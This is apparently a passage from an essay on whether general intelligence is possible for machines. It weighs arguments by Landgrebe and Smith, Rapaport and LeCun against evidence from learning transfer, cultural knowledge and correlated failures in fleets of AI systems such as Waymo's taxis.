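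The argument depends on an unstated premise, that an agent needs an exact model. Landgrebe and Smith mention weather forecasts, which are never accurate over long periods, but people still plan harvests by them. Forecasters cope with the growing errors by starting again from new measurements several times a day. An agent can likewise do well by repeatedly correcting its model, even if the model never becomes good.

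In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, Rapaport (2023) reviews a later book by the same two philosophers and makes several objections of this kind. He objects that they claim mathematical impossibility but offer no proof like Turing's for the halting problem, which shows that no program can decide for every program whether it will ever stop. He argues that they show at most that current methods fall short, and compares them to someone who concludes that nobody can reach the moon because no ladder is long enough. He adds that even the textbook they rely on for their account of complex systems calls such systems "algorithmic".

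Some of their claims can also be checked against later events. In 2021 they wrote that chatbots still couldn't smoothly book a room or a flight, and that long, spontaneous, humanlike conversation was unreachable. They also gave downtown San Francisco as an example of a place where no one could sample the traffic well enough to train a car. Language models now hold long conversations that many people find natural, and Waymo opened its driverless taxi service in San Francisco to the general public in June 2024. Waymo's cars rely on detailed maps and can ask remote staff for help, so they don't show that a machine can drive anywhere, but they do more than the argument implies is possible.

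Landgrebe and Smith can still say that every such system will eventually meet a situation that defeats it. They are probably right, but this is the modest version of the claim.

### People face the same future

People can't list all the uses of a screwdriver in advance either, and they have no exact model of traffic. If facing unforeseeable events rules out general intelligence in a machine, it seems to rule it out in people too. Rapaport uses this point to argue against demanding perfection. People also misjudge emergencies and miss puns, and all thinking depends on leaving out most of the world. He suggests that a self-driving car needs to have fewer serious accidents than human drivers, but not zero.

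This reply from parity works against any argument whose only premise is that the future is open. It doesn't show that machines handle surprises as well as people do, since both could fail sometimes but machines a hundred times as often. A critic such as Jaeger can also reject the comparison because people are organisms, but then he needs to say what organisms can do that algorithms can't. Roli and colleagues admit that the difference might never show in behaviour.

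Lehman and colleagues offer a testable comparison with human drivers, noting that people who learned to drive in America can drive in Britain, if uncomfortably. This is a good test of generalisation, but it is a poor example of the unforeseeable because every such driver has heard that the British drive on the left. A fair comparison would give the machine the same information and would also use surprises that people meet without preparation. People handle those surprises less well than it first appears.

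### Does chess make children better at mathematics?

In 1901 the psychologists Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth trained people to estimate the areas of rectangles. The trainees became much more accurate, but they improved only about a third to a half as much on other shapes or larger sizes. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice at one task helps with another only to the extent that the two share elements. Their conclusion is close to the sceptics' narrowness premise, applied to people.

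Later research has mostly found the same for distant tasks. In 2016 Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet pooled studies of chess lessons and found that children who had them did somewhat better at mathematics. But few of the studies gave the comparison group another new activity, and without one, researchers can't separate the effect of chess from the effect of novelty and attention. In 2019 Sala, Gobet and several colleagues combined earlier analyses of training such as chess lessons, music lessons and memory training. People improved at tasks similar to those they had practised, but the benefit for distant tasks was about zero once the researchers allowed for placebo effects and unpublished failures.

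Other evidence is more favourable. Emmanuel Bigand and Barbara Tillmann reanalysed Sala and Gobet's data on music lessons and found a small benefit. In 2018, Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob pooled data on more than 600,000 people and estimated that each extra year of schooling raises IQ by one to five points. Years of varied practice may therefore build general ability that a few months of chess can't, although a higher test score doesn't necessarily mean a person is better at handling the unfamiliar.

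Explanations also help people adapt to new conditions. In an experiment Charles Judd published in 1908, boys threw darts at an underwater target. Those who had learned how water bends light did no better at first, but they adjusted much faster than the others when Judd changed the target's depth. This fits the theorem that coping with shifts requires a causal model.

People also often fail to use what they know. In 1980 Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak asked people how to destroy a tumour with rays without harming the tissue around it. The answer is to aim many weak rays at it from different directions. Only about 10% of people think of this unaided. In this line of experiments, roughly 30% found the answer after reading a story about an army that divides up to attack a fortress along several roads. About 75% found it once the experimenters hinted that the story was relevant.

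Human generality seems to come mainly from the ability to learn new skills, and much less from carrying old skills over to distant tasks. A chess player who gets no better at mathematics from playing chess can still study mathematics, so poor transfer doesn't show that people lack general intelligence. Sceptics therefore ask too much if they expect a trained system to handle a distant task immediately, but they can fairly expect it to learn the task after a reasonable amount of practice.

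### How general are people?

In December 2025 Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, said there was no such thing as general intelligence, because human intelligence is highly specialised. Demis Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence.

LeCun supported his view with a calculation. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. If each is either on or off, there are 2^1,000,000 possible patterns. A yes-or-no visual task assigns an answer to each pattern, so there are 2^(2^1,000,000) possible tasks. He estimated that 3.2 × 10¹⁵ bits would be enough to describe all the connections in a brain, so there can be at most 2^(3.2 × 10¹⁵) different brains. The exponent in the number of tasks has more than 300,000 digits, while the exponent in the number of brains has 16, so people could perform only a vanishingly small share of the possible tasks.

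LeCun's calculation shows that people aren't universal, but nearly all the tasks it counts are useless. The answers to these tasks have no pattern, as if someone had tossed a coin for each image, so no learner could do better than memorise them. People might be unable to learn almost all of these tasks and still be able to learn most of the ones anybody would ever set.

Hassabis's defence gives little support to the opposite view, because even a 1980s home computer could run any learning program ever written if it had unlimited time and memory. LeCun later said that the disagreement was largely about vocabulary, which seems right, since both men could agree that people learn a wide but limited range of tasks. A machine could learn an equally wide range of tasks without learning all the same ones.

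### One survivor at Cooper Creek

In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills died at Cooper Creek, in the Australian interior, where the Yandruwandha people had lived for generations. The Yandruwandha had given them cakes made from a fern called nardoo. The explorers then made their own nardoo flour, but apparently skipped the steps that stop the fern from destroying vitamin B1. They wasted away even though they ate plenty of it. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

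The anthropologist Joseph Henrich uses this case in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) to argue that people can live in so many environments because groups accumulate knowledge over generations, and that individual cleverness is often not enough. If he is right, much of the robustness that sceptics credit to human intelligence belongs to populations and institutions. Science also works this way, since a field can abandon a false theory even if its inventor never does. A fair comparison would then match a single AI model with one person cut off from everyone else, or a large and varied set of AI systems with humanity.

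Such a set could be much more robust than its members. Suppose each of ten systems has a 30% chance of coping with some surprise, independently of the others. The chance that at least one copes is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. Engineers could then copy the successful system everywhere within days, whereas a successful mussel's traits spread only as fast as its offspring do. None of the ten systems would need to learn anything, but the set would keep changing, like Drexler's collection of services.

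Ten copies of one system would still have only a 30% chance, and today's AI industry is closer to this case. Lehman and colleagues warn that companies train a single agent and release many copies, which fail at the same time. If 1,000 cars each fail on one day in 1,000 for unrelated reasons, a city has about one failure a day. If they all fail in the same rare weather, the average is still one failure a day, but all 1,000 cars stop on the same day.

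Something like this happened on 20 December 2025, when a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco and many Waymo taxis stopped. Waymo said its software could treat a dead light as a four-way stop, but the cars sometimes asked remote staff to confirm. That was reasonable for one car, but the company said too many asked at the same time.

Using models from different companies helps less than one might hope. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Developers train on much the same text and buy similar practice material, so their systems probably share many blind spots.

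A company could maintain a wider variety of systems, but it would have to spend money on some that do slightly worse on ordinary days. Filtering also requires failures that people can survive and recognise. A firm can try ten methods of sorting invoices and keep the best, but nobody should test ten kinds of self-driving car on public roads to find out which one avoids pedestrians. For dangerous work, developers have to do most of the filtering in simulations, which contain only the surprises that a person or program has put in them.
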